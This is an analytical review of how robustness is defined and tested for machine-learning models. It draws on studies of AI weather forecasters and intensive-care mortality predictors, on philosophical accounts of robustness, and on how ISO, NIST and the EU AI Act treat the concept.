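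The missing butterfly effect probably matters little for daily forecasting at present. Selz and Craig estimate that it would matter only if initial errors fell to about a tenth of their current size. After the first two days, errors grew at a similar rate in all their experiments, which agrees with the growing large-scale patterns that Winkler and Denhard found in Pangu-Weather. Selz and Craig name possible exceptions, such as heavy storms over a continent or a tropical cyclone that moves into the middle latitudes.

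A smaller discrepancy also appeared with errors of realistic size. In the 2023 experiment, Pangu-Weather smoothed away some of the differences between its forecasts on the first day. After three days, its DKE was 1.9 times lower than ICON's, so the spread in wind speed was about 27% smaller. A forecaster who relied on that spread would be somewhat too confident.

### Nine models over two years

Over much longer rollouts, stability mostly means that the output remains possible weather, since nobody expects a correct forecast for a particular day next year. In *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?*, Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026) started nine AI models from 1 January 2021 and ran each for two years, in 2,920 six-hour steps. They distinguished models that blow up, with highest or lowest values that grow exponentially, from models that stop reproducing the seasons.

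The original FourCastNet blew up after eight or nine days, while Aurora, Pangu-Weather, DLESyM and SFNO (which has the same architecture as FourCastNetv2) did not. But Pangu-Weather, which receives no information about the date, settled into a state that hardly changed, and its temperatures lost the seasonal cycle after about six months. Its forecast was stable, in the sense that its values stayed within bounds, but wrong about the seasons.

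Other models are accurate for days but become unstable in longer runs. In AIFS, the ECMWF model that had kept its skill in ten-day forecasts from unfamiliar climates, the height of a mid-level pressure surface began to blow up after 16 days. In GenCast, five of the nine variables blew up after 10 to 13 weeks. These failures come too late to affect a forecast for next week, so they are a poor reason to reject either model for that purpose.

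Lehmann and colleagues also found that short-range and long-range quality were only moderately correlated within a single design. They trained small versions of Aurora and tested them at several stages of training. The error in the next forecast step fell steadily, but the accuracy of the seasonal cycle fluctuated from stage to stage. The small versions matched the full Aurora's seasonal cycle with less than a tenth of its parameters.

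The stable models tend to remove noise. Lehmann and colleagues added random noise of one full standard deviation to the starting fields, twice the heaviest noise in the Florence test. Aurora and SFNO turned the noisy fields into realistic weather. Pangu-Weather reduced the noise but settled on unrealistic fields. In GraphCast, the difference between the noisy and clean rollouts grew exponentially. DLESyM amplified the noise quickly but never blew up, so a model can avoid blowing up and still be sensitive to noise in its starting fields.

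Over the first ten days, the difference between a noisy rollout and a clean one shrank while the model was removing the noise, then grew again. The noisy rollout had become plausible weather, but not the weather that the clean start would have led to. A test that stopped when the difference was smallest would overstate how much of the original forecast the model had recovered.

### Realistic weather from a picture of a cat

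Aurora was the most stable of the nine, so Lehmann and colleagues tried stranger inputs, replacing all its surface and atmospheric fields with a picture of a cat. Within about 50 steps, or 12 days, Aurora was producing realistic weather that followed the seasons. As with the random starting fields in the Florence study, the output can't be a forecast of the actual weather.

A realistic forecast that is unrelated to the true state is likely to be worse than a constant one. In the units of the damping example, where the true state has a variance of 1, always forecasting the average gives a mean squared error of 1. A realistic but unrelated state varies as much as the true one, so its mean squared error is 1 + 1 = 2. A map full of convincing storms in the wrong places would therefore have about twice the error of a map of average conditions. It would also be more dangerous, because a forecaster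 who saw only the finished map would have little reason to suspect the input.

Aurora's stability did not extend to every input. When Lehmann and colleagues replaced the fixed maps of land and sea, soil type and terrain with random values, its rollout degenerated, even when the atmospheric input was correct. A small version trained without these maps remained stable, which suggests that the full model is sensitive to them because it has learned to rely on them.

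Aurora and AIFS also take the date as an input. Lehmann and colleagues gave both models the real atmosphere of 1 January labelled as 1 June. Within days the forecasts shifted to temperatures typical of June, even though the date was the only wrong value among millions. A noise test that perturbs only the weather fields would not find this weakness, and neither would a range check.

Such a strong pull towards normal seasonal weather suggests that the models may be replaying weather from their training data. In one of two tests of this, Lehmann and colleagues started five rollouts from different random noise and measured how much they differed. The rollouts varied about as much as the training data at the surface, and about a third as much higher in the atmosphere. So they did not all repeat a single sequence from the training data.

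They also compared each state in a year-long rollout with the training data from the same time of year, and calculated

distance to the nearest training state / distance to the second nearest.

A copy of one training state would be much closer to that state than to the next closest, so the ratio of the two distances would be near zero. A state counted as memorized if the ratio was 0.5 or less. For both Aurora and SFNO, the ratio stayed close to 1.

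This is good evidence against exact copying but weaker evidence against looser kinds of reuse, because a state halfway between two training states would also have a ratio of 1. An imperfect copy could also score close to 1 if the training data contain two very similar states from the same spell of weather. Lehmann and colleagues call the behaviour genuine generalization, and the variety of the rollouts supports that interpretation. But simulated weather that is new and realistic may still be unrelated to the actual weather.

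In ten-year rollouts, the stable models also simulated extremes poorly. Aurora and DLESyM made hot events too mild in the five regions studied. SFNO made them too mild in the southern regions and too hot in the northern ones. None of the three consistently matched how often extremes occur in ERA5. The forecasts were also smoother than ERA5 in most variables, and most of this smoothing appeared in the first steps. Models that damp uncertain detail would be expected to produce smoother forecasts and milder extremes, but SFNO's excess heat in the north needs another explanation.

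### When the patient gets worse and the forecast doesn't move

In medicine, a forecast that stays the same while a patient gets worse can mean that the patient doesn't get help. In *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions*, Pias, Afrose and colleagues (2025) tested models that use 48 hours of measurements, such as heart rate, blood pressure and breathing rate, to predict whether a patient in intensive care will die in hospital. Pias and colleagues define responsiveness as a model's ability to react to substantial changes in its inputs, and contrast it with robustness to small disturbances.

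The researchers took records of real patients who had survived with healthy readings and changed one or more readings to dangerous levels. This produced 177,507 synthetic cases, nearly all of which should have triggered a warning. According to the abstract, the models failed to recognize 66% of the injuries. That figure applies to the synthetic cases, not to real patients, and results varied widely between models and tests.

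| Share of cases recognized | Logistic regression | LSTM | Channel-wise LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reading in a dangerous range | 37.7% | 37.8% | 22.4% |
| Several readings in a dangerous range | 6.2% | 45.7% | 69.3% |
| One reading worsening over 48 hours | 2 of 9 | 5 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| Three readings worsening over 48 hours | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

(An LSTM is a neural network for data that arrive in sequence, and the channel-wise version processes each measurement separately before combining them.)

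Logistic regression did so badly with several dangerous readings partly because its predicted risk can only rise or only fall as a reading increases. Very slow and very fast breathing are both dangerous, but the model can predict higher risk for only one of them. When Pias and colleagues raised six vital signs to critical levels together, the model's predicted risk fell in every case.

The channel-wise LSTM's predicted risk hardly changed in response to some inputs and moved in the wrong direction for others. A body temperature below 34 °C raised the predicted risk to at most 0.08, short of the 0.22 needed for an alarm. For a brain-injured patient with open eyes, normal speech and no movement, the model predicted a risk of 0.01. The predicted risk was 0.58 when the patient could move a little, even though that is a better sign.

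There are reasons not to read the 66% as a rate of missed deaths. The cases with altered vital signs came from only a handful of original records, so their number exaggerates the amount of independent evidence. Doctors reviewed 18 of the cases, and the rest were labeled using published ranges of healthy and dangerous values. A patient with one dangerous reading who is otherwise in perfect health may well survive, in which case a low predicted risk would be right. Pias and colleagues also acknowledge that the synthetic cases differ a lot from the training data, which makes poor results somewhat unsurprising, but they still consider the results unacceptable because patients like these could appear in a real ward. None of these objections explains why the predicted risk should fall when six vital signs become critical.

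The likely cause resembles the one Selz and Craig suggest for weather models. Most readings in the training data lie near the middle of the range, so the models had few examples of dangerous values to learn from. Giving more weight to the patients who died, or adding artificial examples of them, did not solve the problem. A transformer, a newer type of neural network, responded better than the LSTM but still missed very slow breathing and high fever.

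The problem also occurred outside intensive care. A model of five-year breast cancer survival never issued a warning when Pias and colleagues increased only tumour size. A similar model for lung cancer issued one in 80% of such cases.

Pias and colleagues warn that training medical models for a small Lipschitz constant, K, could make them even less responsive. They did not train such a model, but arithmetic supports the warning. Suppose a patient at 37 °C has a predicted risk of 0.02, and the alarm should sound if the temperature falls to 34 °C. If the risk must rise by 0.20 over those three degrees to trigger the alarm, K has to be at least 0.067 per degree. A model trained to keep K below this value will miss the alarm.

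The same arithmetic shows that a model can be both steady and responsive. If the risk rises evenly over the three degrees, a thermometer error of 0.2 °C changes it by only about 0.013. Steadiness and responsiveness conflict when an ordinary thermometer error is as large as a dangerous change in the patient's temperature. The ward then needs a better thermometer or a second reading.

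## Can one account cover all these definitions?

Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, propose a single definition of robustness for machine learning, meant to cover all the kinds researchers discuss. They note that three influential textbooks have no index entry for the word and that surveys tend to cover only one kind, such as resistance to deliberate attacks. In their view, the word came to have several meanings because people want robustness for different purposes. They deny that these meanings are unrelated, or that a better-defined concept such as generalization could replace robustness.

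### Target, modifier, domain and tolerance

The definition requires four choices. The target is whatever has to stay stable, and the modifier is whatever changes. The domain is the range of changes under consideration, and the tolerance is how far the target may move. A target T is robust to a modifier M if

d(T, T | do(M = m)) ≤ α for every m in D,

where D is the domain, α is the tolerance, and d measures the distance between the target's ordinary value and its value after someone sets the modifier to m. For the town council that salts its roads, T could be the forecast, M the thermometer reading, and D all faults of up to 2 °C. The rule x − 6 is then robust with a tolerance of 2 °C but not with a tolerance of 1 °C.

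Requiring a model to be robust to every possible change makes little sense, because any model performs badly on some distribution of data. Robustness is trivial when the change has no effect on the forecast, such as a change in the colour of the computer that produces it. The right tolerance depends on how the model is used. Freiesleben and Grote would allow less variation in a model that supports clinical decisions than in one that detects emails from fraudulent academic publishers.

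The notation do(M = m), from research on causation, means that someone sets M to m instead of waiting for m to occur. Suppose weather stations tend to fail in storms. Forecasts made without those stations will have larger errors than usual even if the model doesn't need the stations, because storms are hard to forecast. To find out whether the missing data matter, a tester has to delete the stations' data from a complete record and rerun the model. The definition requires only that the target would stay within the tolerance if someone ran this test, whether or not anyone does.

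Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, object to this causal reading. They find it strange to say that changing an assumption "causes" a model's result to change when the result follows from the assumptions by deduction. Freiesleben and Grote anticipated this objection and reply that models run on physical computers, and that a causal description also works for a pure function, though it means "taking a sledgehammer to crack a nut". The dispute makes no difference for the rule x − 6, since anyone can calculate the effect of a fault. The causal reading is more useful when the data have causes of their own, as with the storms, or when the model itself changes the data. If a bank uses a model to score loan applicants, some applicants will make small transactions just to raise their scores, which changes the data the model receives.

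### Changing the training data

Most of the definitions discussed so far change the input or the conditions of use. Two older fields change the training data.

Robust statistics studies how far a few bad records can move an estimate. Suppose the council learned its six-degree rule by averaging the overnight drop in temperature over 1,200 nights, and the computer stored one missing value as 9999. The average drop would rise from 6 °C to about 14.3 °C, and the council would salt the roads whenever the evening temperature was 14.3 °C or lower. The median drop would barely change. A standard measure of robustness is the breakdown point, the share of records that must be corrupted to move an estimate arbitrarily far. A single record is enough to do this to the average, but the median requires corrupting about half of them.

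A training procedure has algorithmic stability β if replacing one training example with another genuine one never changes the trained model's loss on any case by more than β. If overnight temperature drops always lie between 0 and 12 °C, replacing one of 1,200 nights changes the average drop by at most 12/1,200, or 0.01 °C. The average is therefore very stable in this sense, although one absurd record can still make it badly wrong.

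Both fit Freiesleben and Grote's account, because the modifier can be any step before the target in building or using a model. But Freiesleben and Grote concentrate on changes that occur while a model is in use, and discuss deliberate corruption of the training data only in a footnote. The table restates each definition in their terms.

| Definition | Target | Modifier | Domain | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
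| Noise stability | Average movement of the forecast | Amount of random noise in the input | Noise levels up to a limit | Largest acceptable average movement |
| Worst-case robustness | Loss on one case | The input | Every perturbation up to size e | Largest acceptable rise in loss |
| Accuracy under shift | Average loss | Distribution of the data in use | A stated set of distributions | Largest acceptable rise in average loss |
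| Robust statistics | The fitted estimate | The training records | Any values in a limited share of records | Largest acceptable movement |
| Algorithmic stability | Loss on any case | The training set | Replacement of one example | β |
| Stability of explanations | The explanation of a prediction | The input, or the model | Similar inputs, or similar models | Largest acceptable change in the explanation |
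| "Graceful" and "stable" (Roy) | Open: forecast, accuracy or plausibility | Open: some unspecified part of the input | Open: "imperfect or unexpected" | Open |

Roy's wording suggests a modifier (the inputs) and a target (the prediction), but it doesn't fully specify either, and it sets no domain or tolerance.

Tocchetti and colleagues, who surveyed 380 papers, call a model robust if its performance is insensitive to errors in its own parameters. None of the weather tests used this general definition, but it also fits the account, with performance as the target and the parameters as the modifier.

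Some of the other definitions fit only after an adjustment. Bell-curve noise has no upper limit, so if the modifier were the individual perturbation, "every m" would include absurdly large ones. The table therefore treats the amount of noise as the modifier and averages over the random draws. The usual formulas for worst-case loss and for risk on a new distribution measure the level of loss, but Freiesleben and Grote's formula measures a change, so the table uses the rise in loss for both. This changes what the two definitions mean. For example, with a tolerance of 10 points, only one of the two image classifiers that Taori and colleagues compared is robust. Its accuracy dropped less than the other's, even though it was the less accurate of the two after the shift.

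### Florence in these terms

In the hurricane test by Lizerbram and colleagues, the target can be the average track error and the modifier can be independent noise. With a domain of up to 10% noise, FourCastNetv2 meets almost any sensible tolerance, because the error hardly changed. If the domain extends to 50%, the model meets only a generous tolerance. If the modifier is a constant bias instead, the model fails even at the smallest bias they tested.

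The formula alone is not enough to conclude that the model isn't robust for the storm's intensity. It measures only the change from the forecast without added noise, in which the storm was already too weak. Lizerbram and colleagues do not report how much the storm's strength varied with the noise. If it varied little, the model satisfies the formula for intensity even though it consistently predicts too weak a storm.

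### How a poor model can pass

Freiesleben and Grote would deal with intensity by first requiring adequate performance in ordinary conditions. If a model predicts badly on data like its training data, they write, "robustness is the least of its problems". But they state the requirement in two ways. They call good ordinary performance a necessary condition for robustness, so a predictor that always returns 2 °C would not be robust. They also write that an analysis of robustness is only meaningful once ordinary performance is sufficient, so the same predictor would be robust, but analysis of its robustness would be meaningless. The formula agrees with the second version. They don't give a minimum level of performance for either version.

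The formula also has a smaller flaw. Because d is a distance, a large improvement counts as a failure. With a strict enough tolerance, AIFS would fail because its early forecasts improved in the simulated climate of 2049. Counting only losses of performance would solve this.

Tibo and colleagues prove a result that shows how to combine a classifier's robustness with its accuracy. Suppose a classifier has accuracy a on ordinary data. A random perturbation changes the correct answer with probability ε and the classifier's answer with probability δ. Then its accuracy on perturbed data is at least

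a − ε − δ.

If a frost-warning program is right on 90% of evenings, and perturbations change the correct answer on 2% of evenings and the program's answer on 5%, the program is still right on at least 83%. In a town with frost on 40% of evenings, a program that always answers "no frost" has an accuracy of 60%. Its answer never changes, so its δ is zero, and with the same 2% change in correct answers its guaranteed accuracy is 58%. Anyone who sees both the accuracy and δ will notice that the accuracy is poor.

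The guarantee is useful for small faults but not for large shifts. If we treat a warmer climate as a perturbation of today's weather, many of the perturbed days would have different outcomes from the originals, so ε would be large and the guarantee almost useless.

### Could an existing concept do the same job?

Extrapolation means prediction outside the range of the training data. Freiesleben and Grote argue that it assumes the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same, whereas robustness also covers cases in which that relation changes. Their example is COVID-19. Later variants caused less loss of smell, so a model trained on symptoms from 2020 would misjudge patients in 2022. Freiesleben and Grote call this a label shift, which is not quite right, because in a label shift each disease keeps its usual symptoms. The example still supports their argument, since the relation between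 symptoms and disease did change. The council's thermometer gives another reason to distinguish the two concepts. A false reading of 7 °C is well within the training data, so the model does not have to extrapolate, but the forecast still changes by two degrees.

Generalization is harder to separate from robustness. In the usual sense, a model generalizes if it has low error on new data from the training distribution. This differs from robustness to a shift in that distribution. When Sun and colleagues trained copies of FourCastNet on data without strong cyclones, the copies forecast ordinary weather well but could not forecast a strong cyclone.

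However, researchers also speak of generalization to other distributions, and Freiesleben and Grote's case against this broader concept is weaker. They object that it has no success conditions, because it doesn't specify which distribution the model must generalize to or how large a drop in performance is acceptable. But their own definition leaves the same choices to the user, and a claim about generalization can include them, for example "at most 5 points less accurate in hospitals with a newer scanner". They also argue that robustness applies to more than performance, since a single prediction or an explanation can be robust. That makes robustness broader than generalization, but the two terms mean nearly the same thing when the target is performance in use.

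Their own examples make robustness even harder to separate from generalization. They count a failure caused by an unrepresentative training sample as a robustness problem, even if the conditions never changed. Ordinary generalization is then both a kind of robustness and a precondition for it. Algorithmic stability links the two mathematically. If replacing one training example changes the loss on any case by at most β, then the expected loss on new cases from the same distribution exceeds the expected training loss by at most β. So a model that is robust to changes in its training set will do about as well on new data as on its training data. This doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a model that always gives the same forecast has a β of zero but does equally badly on both.

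### Likely and unlikely changes

The third candidate is uncertainty estimation, which measures how uncertainty about the data or the model carries through to the result. Freiesleben and Grote see two main differences between this and their own definition of robustness. An uncertainty estimate gives more weight to likely changes, while their definition treats every change in the domain equally. It also shows how large the uncertainty is, while their definition gives only a yes or a no.

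A yes-or-no verdict can hide how often a model exceeds the tolerance. If the tolerance is 1 °C, a model that exceeds it for one fault in a million fails, and so does a model that exceeds it for every third fault. Much of what other researchers call robustness would also count as uncertainty under this distinction, including Scher and Trügler's probability that natural errors leave a prediction unchanged. Averaging over the noise, as in the table, brings such measures back within the definition of robustness, so the distinction depends partly on how a tester describes the modifier.

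Freiesleben and Grote have a good reason to treat possible changes equally in some cases. Nobody can say how likely a hospital is to buy a different scanner, and a model's users may want protection against that change whatever its probability. The frequencies of instrument errors, however, are often known, and ignoring them discards useful information.

The framework of Tibo and colleagues uses that information. Their score for a classifier is

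R = ∫ H(ρ(x)) G(x) dx,

where ρ(x) is the probability that a random perturbation of the input x leaves the answer unchanged, H selects the worst-case or the average-case version, and G gives each input a weight, such as how often it occurs. The result is a degree of robustness instead of a verdict. But the framework covers only changes to a classifier's inputs, and has no place for changed training data or for explanations. A tester can also get degrees from Freiesleben and Grote's formula, by reporting the smallest tolerance that the model meets for each domain. For the council's rule, that tolerance equals the size of the largest fault.

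Hornischer (2026), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, cites their account as a unified analysis and proves that a strict yes-or-no version can require too much. Suppose the council required that a decision to salt the roads never change when the temperature reading changes by less than 0.1 °C. If the program sends the lorries out at 5 °C, it must also send them out at 5.09 °C, then at 5.18 °C, and so on up to summer temperatures. Only a program that always salts or never salts can meet the requirement. Similarly, any classifier held to such a requirement must give every realistic input the same label if a series of small, realistic changes can turn any realistic input into any other. A more general theorem in the paper reaches a similar conclusion from four plausible-looking principles, without assuming a particular measure of distance.

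This problem affects decisions more than numerical forecasts. If the reading x changes by 0.1 °C, the forecast x − 6 also changes by only 0.1 °C, which a small tolerance allows.

Hornischer considers two possible solutions. The first lets the protected range differ between inputs, so each decision only has to stay the same under changes up to some size, however small. This requirement is too weak. Suppose a typical neural network reports a stop sign when its estimated probability exceeds 0.9. Because the estimate changes continuously, it stays above 0.9 under small enough changes, so every stop sign report would count as robust, however badly the network was trained. The second solution requires a decision to stay the same under most random changes, say more than 70% of them, with small changes more likely than large ones. If the thermometer's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation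 of 1 °C, the decision to salt at a reading of 5 °C has an 84% chance of staying the same, so it counts as robust. At 5.8 °C the chance is only 58%, so the decision doesn't count. Hornischer finds this version promising but thinks it needs further work.

### When the target ought to change

The definition allows many possible targets and modifiers, but it doesn't cover every requirement. It can only limit how much a target changes, so it cannot require a change, even for targets where a lack of change is a fault.

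Saliency maps, for example, highlight the parts of an image that supposedly led a model to its answer. As Schuster and Boge recount, earlier researchers compared the maps for trained networks with those for untrained networks with random parameters, and found them strikingly similar. The maps were very stable when the model changed, which is good evidence that they did not explain the model. Freiesleben and Grote mention the same result as a case in which robustness is a bad sign.

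Schuster and Boge therefore set two conditions for a method of explanation. Let z and z′ be two cases, each an input with the model's output, and let X(z) be the explanation for z:

if d′(z, z′) < ε, then d(X(z), X(z′)) < δ;

if d′(z, z′) > ε′, then d(X(z), X(z′)) > δ′.

Consistency requires that similar cases get similar explanations and clearly different cases get different ones. Different explanation methods should also agree, but in some studies two popular methods, SHAP and LIME, rarely did. Consistency doesn't guarantee that an explanation is correct.

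They propose these conditions only for explanations, but a similar pair would improve a definition of robust forecasting. The forecast should change little when the input has small faults and a lot when the outcome is very different, at least where the input contains enough information to tell the outcomes apart. The constant predictor would fail the second condition, as would the intensive-care models that Pias and colleagues tested, wherever the predicted risk stayed flat as a patient went from healthy to critical.

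## Which definition do standards and laws use?

Official texts on AI robustness mostly require a system to keep performing well and rarely require its output to stay the same. The European Union's AI Act also requires high-risk systems to be resilient to faults. None of these texts gives a number for how far performance may fall or how large a fault a system must withstand.

### ISO, NIST and the AI Act

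The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly publish the main international standards. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) points out that copyright restricts access to these standards, so researchers often rely on other definitions. According to the paper, the technical report ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, an overview of ways to assess neural networks, describes robustness as an AI system's ability to maintain its level of performance "under any circumstances".

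No useful forecaster can meet this definition if it is read literally, because every model performs badly on some data. The words "its level" also make the definition too easy to meet, since the predictor that always forecasts 2 °C performs equally poorly whatever the thermometer shows.

Tamponi and colleagues draw on ISO/IEC 25059, a quality standard for AI systems, to define performance as how well a system does its intended tasks and to list possible threats, including unseen, biased, adversarial or invalid data, external interference and environmental conditions. A tester still has to choose a metric, and the ones Tamponi and colleagues cite from TR 24029-1, such as precision and recall, are for classifiers. These would suit a frost warning, but not a temperature forecast or a storm track.

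In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, list validity, reliability, safety, security and resilience among the framework's characteristics of trustworthy AI. On that summary, the framework is closer to defining robustness as maintained performance than as stable output. They add that neither the framework nor the AI Act is detailed enough to serve as a specification for robustness audits.

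Article 15 of the AI Act, which the European Commission reproduces in *Article 15*, sets the duties for high-risk systems. Under paragraph 1, their accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity must each reach an "appropriate" level and stay consistent over the system's whole life. Paragraph 2 requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, and paragraph 3 requires the instructions for use to declare the system's accuracy. Under paragraph 4, systems must be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies". Paragraph 5 covers attacks. Tamponi and colleagues cite the duty on errors and faults as paragraph 3, but it is in paragraph 4 of the official text. They also report that Recital 75, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, mentions unexpected situations.

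| Text | Requirement or aim | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 | Maintained performance "under any circumstances" | Acceptable loss; any limit on the circumstances |
| ISO/IEC 25059 | Good performance of the intended tasks, with a list of threats | Metric; severity of the threats; acceptable loss |
| NIST framework | Validity, reliability and resilience, among others | How to audit robustness |
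| AI Act, Article 15(1) | Consistent accuracy and robustness | What level is "appropriate" |
| AI Act, Article 15(4) | Resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies | Size of the faults; what "as possible" includes |
| AI Act, Article 15(5) | Resilience to attacks | How capable the attacker is |
| Roy's definition | Graceful handling and a stable prediction | Both terms; whether the prediction must be accurate |

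Errors and unexpected situations are close to Roy's "imperfect or unexpected inputs". The main difference is that the Act requires resilience and appropriate accuracy instead of a stable prediction.

### What Article 15 would require of a forecaster

If the council's road-salting forecaster were a high-risk AI system, the always-2 °C predictor would struggle to comply, because its accuracy must be appropriate and stated in the instructions. But paragraph 3 does not specify the conditions under which accuracy must be measured. An average over ordinary weather would have hidden the failure of the FourCastNet copies that Sun and colleagues trained on data without strong cyclones.

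The article also contains two different standards of effort. One good thermometer might provide an "appropriate" level of robustness, but making the system "as resilient as possible" might mean buying a second and a third, and the article doesn't specify when the council could stop. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) also identifies legal shortcomings in these provisions.

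Paragraph 4 allows robustness to be achieved through technical redundancy, including "backup or fail-safe plans". Comparing the thermometer's reading with those from nearby stations is a form of redundancy, and an alarm that withholds the forecast is a fail-safe. A forecaster that rejects a bad input could therefore comply with the Act without producing the stable prediction that Roy's definition requires.

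The same paragraph covers systems that keep learning while in use and whose biased outputs may influence their later inputs. For example, a hospital's model might flag patients at risk of dying. If doctors save most of them, the model learns that patients with such readings usually survive and gives fewer warnings, although the readings are as dangerous as before. A weather rollout also uses its outputs as inputs, but only within a single forecast and without learning, so this rule does not seem to apply to it.

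Machine-learning researchers usually treat resistance to adversarial examples as a kind of robustness, but Article 15 treats it as cybersecurity. Random noise like that in the Florence test would fall under paragraph 4, and Imgrund and colleagues' attacks on GenCast would fall under paragraph 5. A provider (the company that develops a system or has it developed) may have to prove robustness and cybersecurity separately. According to Owotogbe and colleagues, a provider that breaches its duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

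### Robust in what respect, and against what?

Tamponi and colleagues think anyone who claims a system is robust should specify both the aspect of performance that must stay stable ("robustness of what") and the changes the system must withstand ("robustness to what"). These correspond roughly to what Freiesleben and Grote, whom they cite, call the target and the modifier. But Tamponi and colleagues allow only performance as the target, and they assume that the system already works well in normal conditions.

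They do not fully distinguish stable output from stable performance. They name stability of performance as the idea behind all the definitions, but then express it as small changes in input causing small changes in output. These are not the same, because a fault in the council's thermometer can change the forecast without increasing its error. Their later, more careful definition refers only to performance.

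Three "contextual drivers" determine which changes matter and how to test for them:

- **Use case.** In a video filter for children, blocking some harmless videos is better than showing a harmful one. In shoplifter detection, some false alarms may be acceptable if the system catches most thieves. The two systems therefore need different measures of performance. The council is more like the shop, since a wasted trip by the lorries costs less than an icy road.
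- **Data.** Images can be blurred or noisy, while text can contain typing errors or unusual phrasing. In weather data, a realistic test has to include errors that extend over whole regions.
- **Model.** Architecture and training affect which changes do harm. A model that makes rollouts needs a test of how errors grow from step to step, which a one-step rule does not.

To show how much context matters, Tamponi and colleagues compare two medical studies that used convolutional neural networks to detect disease in images. One team tested a kidney-cancer classifier with six adversarial attacks, each at three strengths. The other trained a tuberculosis classifier on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen, China, and tested it on American ones. Both teams measured how well the network separated sick from healthy cases before and after the images changed, but their tests had little else in common.

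The comparison shows that researchers choose different tests, but not that each system needed only the test it got. The kidney-cancer team also used training and test images from different sources, so a change of hospital was relevant there too. A poorly chosen test can therefore be mistaken for one suited to its context.

### One general standard or many specific ones?

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, favours a small number of general requirements for all sectors, with sector-specific rules only where strictly necessary. Tamponi and colleagues, who report this position, grant that general standards are more efficient to develop and maintain. With general standards, a company that sells similar models to hospitals and power companies would also need to learn only one set of terms. Writing separate standards for every field would take time, and the general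 ones are already late.

The Centre also expects the general requirements to be "sufficiently prescriptive and clear" for particular uses. Tamponi and colleagues consider this combination hardly feasible. They note that the Commission's formal request to the European standards bodies allows specifications for particular fields and encourages them where relevant. The standards should at least offer a range of technical options with guidance on applying them.

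They propose general standards that would set principles and terms, and standards for each field that would list the likely perturbations, with their causes and remedies. A regularly updated repository would collect recommended tests, benchmarks and sandboxes (test environments supervised by a national authority). Providers could suggest new methods for the repository between official updates.

The proposal calls for an exhaustive list of perturbations for each field, which looks difficult because, as it acknowledges, nobody can realistically identify every risk. Providers would also have a reason to suggest tests that their own systems pass. The proposal treats these suggestions as information only, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

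Tamponi and colleagues also want general standards, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to. A general standard can require every provider to state what must stay stable, under which changes and within what limit. But it can't set the limit itself, because knowing the acceptable error in a hurricane's predicted track doesn't help a hospital decide the acceptable error in a patient's predicted risk.

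### Requirements for a robustness audit

Owotogbe and colleagues offer some evidence that a general standard of this kind is possible. They define a robustness claim as a statement that specifies the system or component, the behaviour it will maintain, the conditions under which it will maintain it, and the acceptance criteria. An audit then assesses whether the available evidence supports the claim.

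By this definition, the statement that FourCastNetv2 "proves robust" is not a claim an auditor could check, because Lizerbram and colleagues set no limit on the track error. A checkable version would be that FourCastNetv2's average track error over 84 hours stays below 100 km, for a named set of storms, with independent noise of up to 10%. (The 100 km is only an example.)

The definition is neutral between stability and accuracy, because the acceptance criterion can be a minimum accuracy, a maximum change in the output or a maximum probability of error. A provider could therefore make a true claim about the always-2 °C predictor by promising only that its output won't change. An auditor would have to approve the claim, and only a reader who noticed that it lacked an accuracy criterion would see the problem.

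Owotogbe and colleagues screened 2,890 publications and reviewed 74 of them to find out what robustness audits should cover. They derived 43 "meta-requirements", which apply to robustness audits in general and leave the choice of test to the auditor. They then asked 128 practitioners to rate each requirement. Of the 5,504 ratings, 81.2% were in agreement or strong agreement, and 41 of the 43 requirements met the researchers' threshold for strong support. The researchers added a 44th requirement based on the practitioners' comments.

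The requirements respond to gaps in earlier guidance on audits. An audit should make clear:

- what the provider claims, and which parts of the system the claim covers;
- which failures and changes in conditions the tests must include;
- what evidence a conclusion needs, and what its limitations are;
- when a change in the system or its surroundings calls for a new assessment.

The 44th requirement concerns external components and suppliers. It matters for AI weather models, which often start from an estimate of the atmosphere made by another organization. If that organization changes its methods, the forecasts may change even though the model has not.

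High agreement is only modest evidence for the list, because few professionals would object to an audit that documents its scope. Owotogbe and colleagues acknowledge that their literature search, which required terms such as "practitioner" and "interview" or "survey", may have missed relevant studies. They have not tried the requirements in a real audit, so their survey shows that practitioners find the requirements sensible but does not show whether the requirements catch fragile systems.

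### Which forecasters does the AI Act cover?

Article 15 does not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) did not change its wording but postponed the duties for high-risk systems, which had been due to start in August 2026. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and on 2 August 2028 for products covered by the laws in Annex I and for their safety components. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

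Annex I covers medical devices. Models that predict deaths in intensive care, like those Pias and colleagues tested, could therefore be high-risk from August 2028 if they count as medical devices that need an outside assessment.

Power grids fall under the second point of Annex III (reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu), which covers safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The European Commission interprets this narrowly in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). According to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a summary by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, the system must directly protect the infrastructure, and its user must be an organization officially designated as a "critical entity". Several examples in the Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* involve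 forecasting or monitoring.

| System | High-risk? | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of electricity demand | No | Other systems handle the core safety functions |
| Forecasts of grid imbalances, for instance every 15 minutes | No | No direct link to potential harm |
| Warnings of power cuts, sent to a control centre | No | Only one precaution among several |
| Detection of anomalies that affect grid stability or shutdowns | Yes | Supports decisions about critical functions |
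| Forecasts of sewage overflow that affects drinking water | Yes | Safety component of the water supply |

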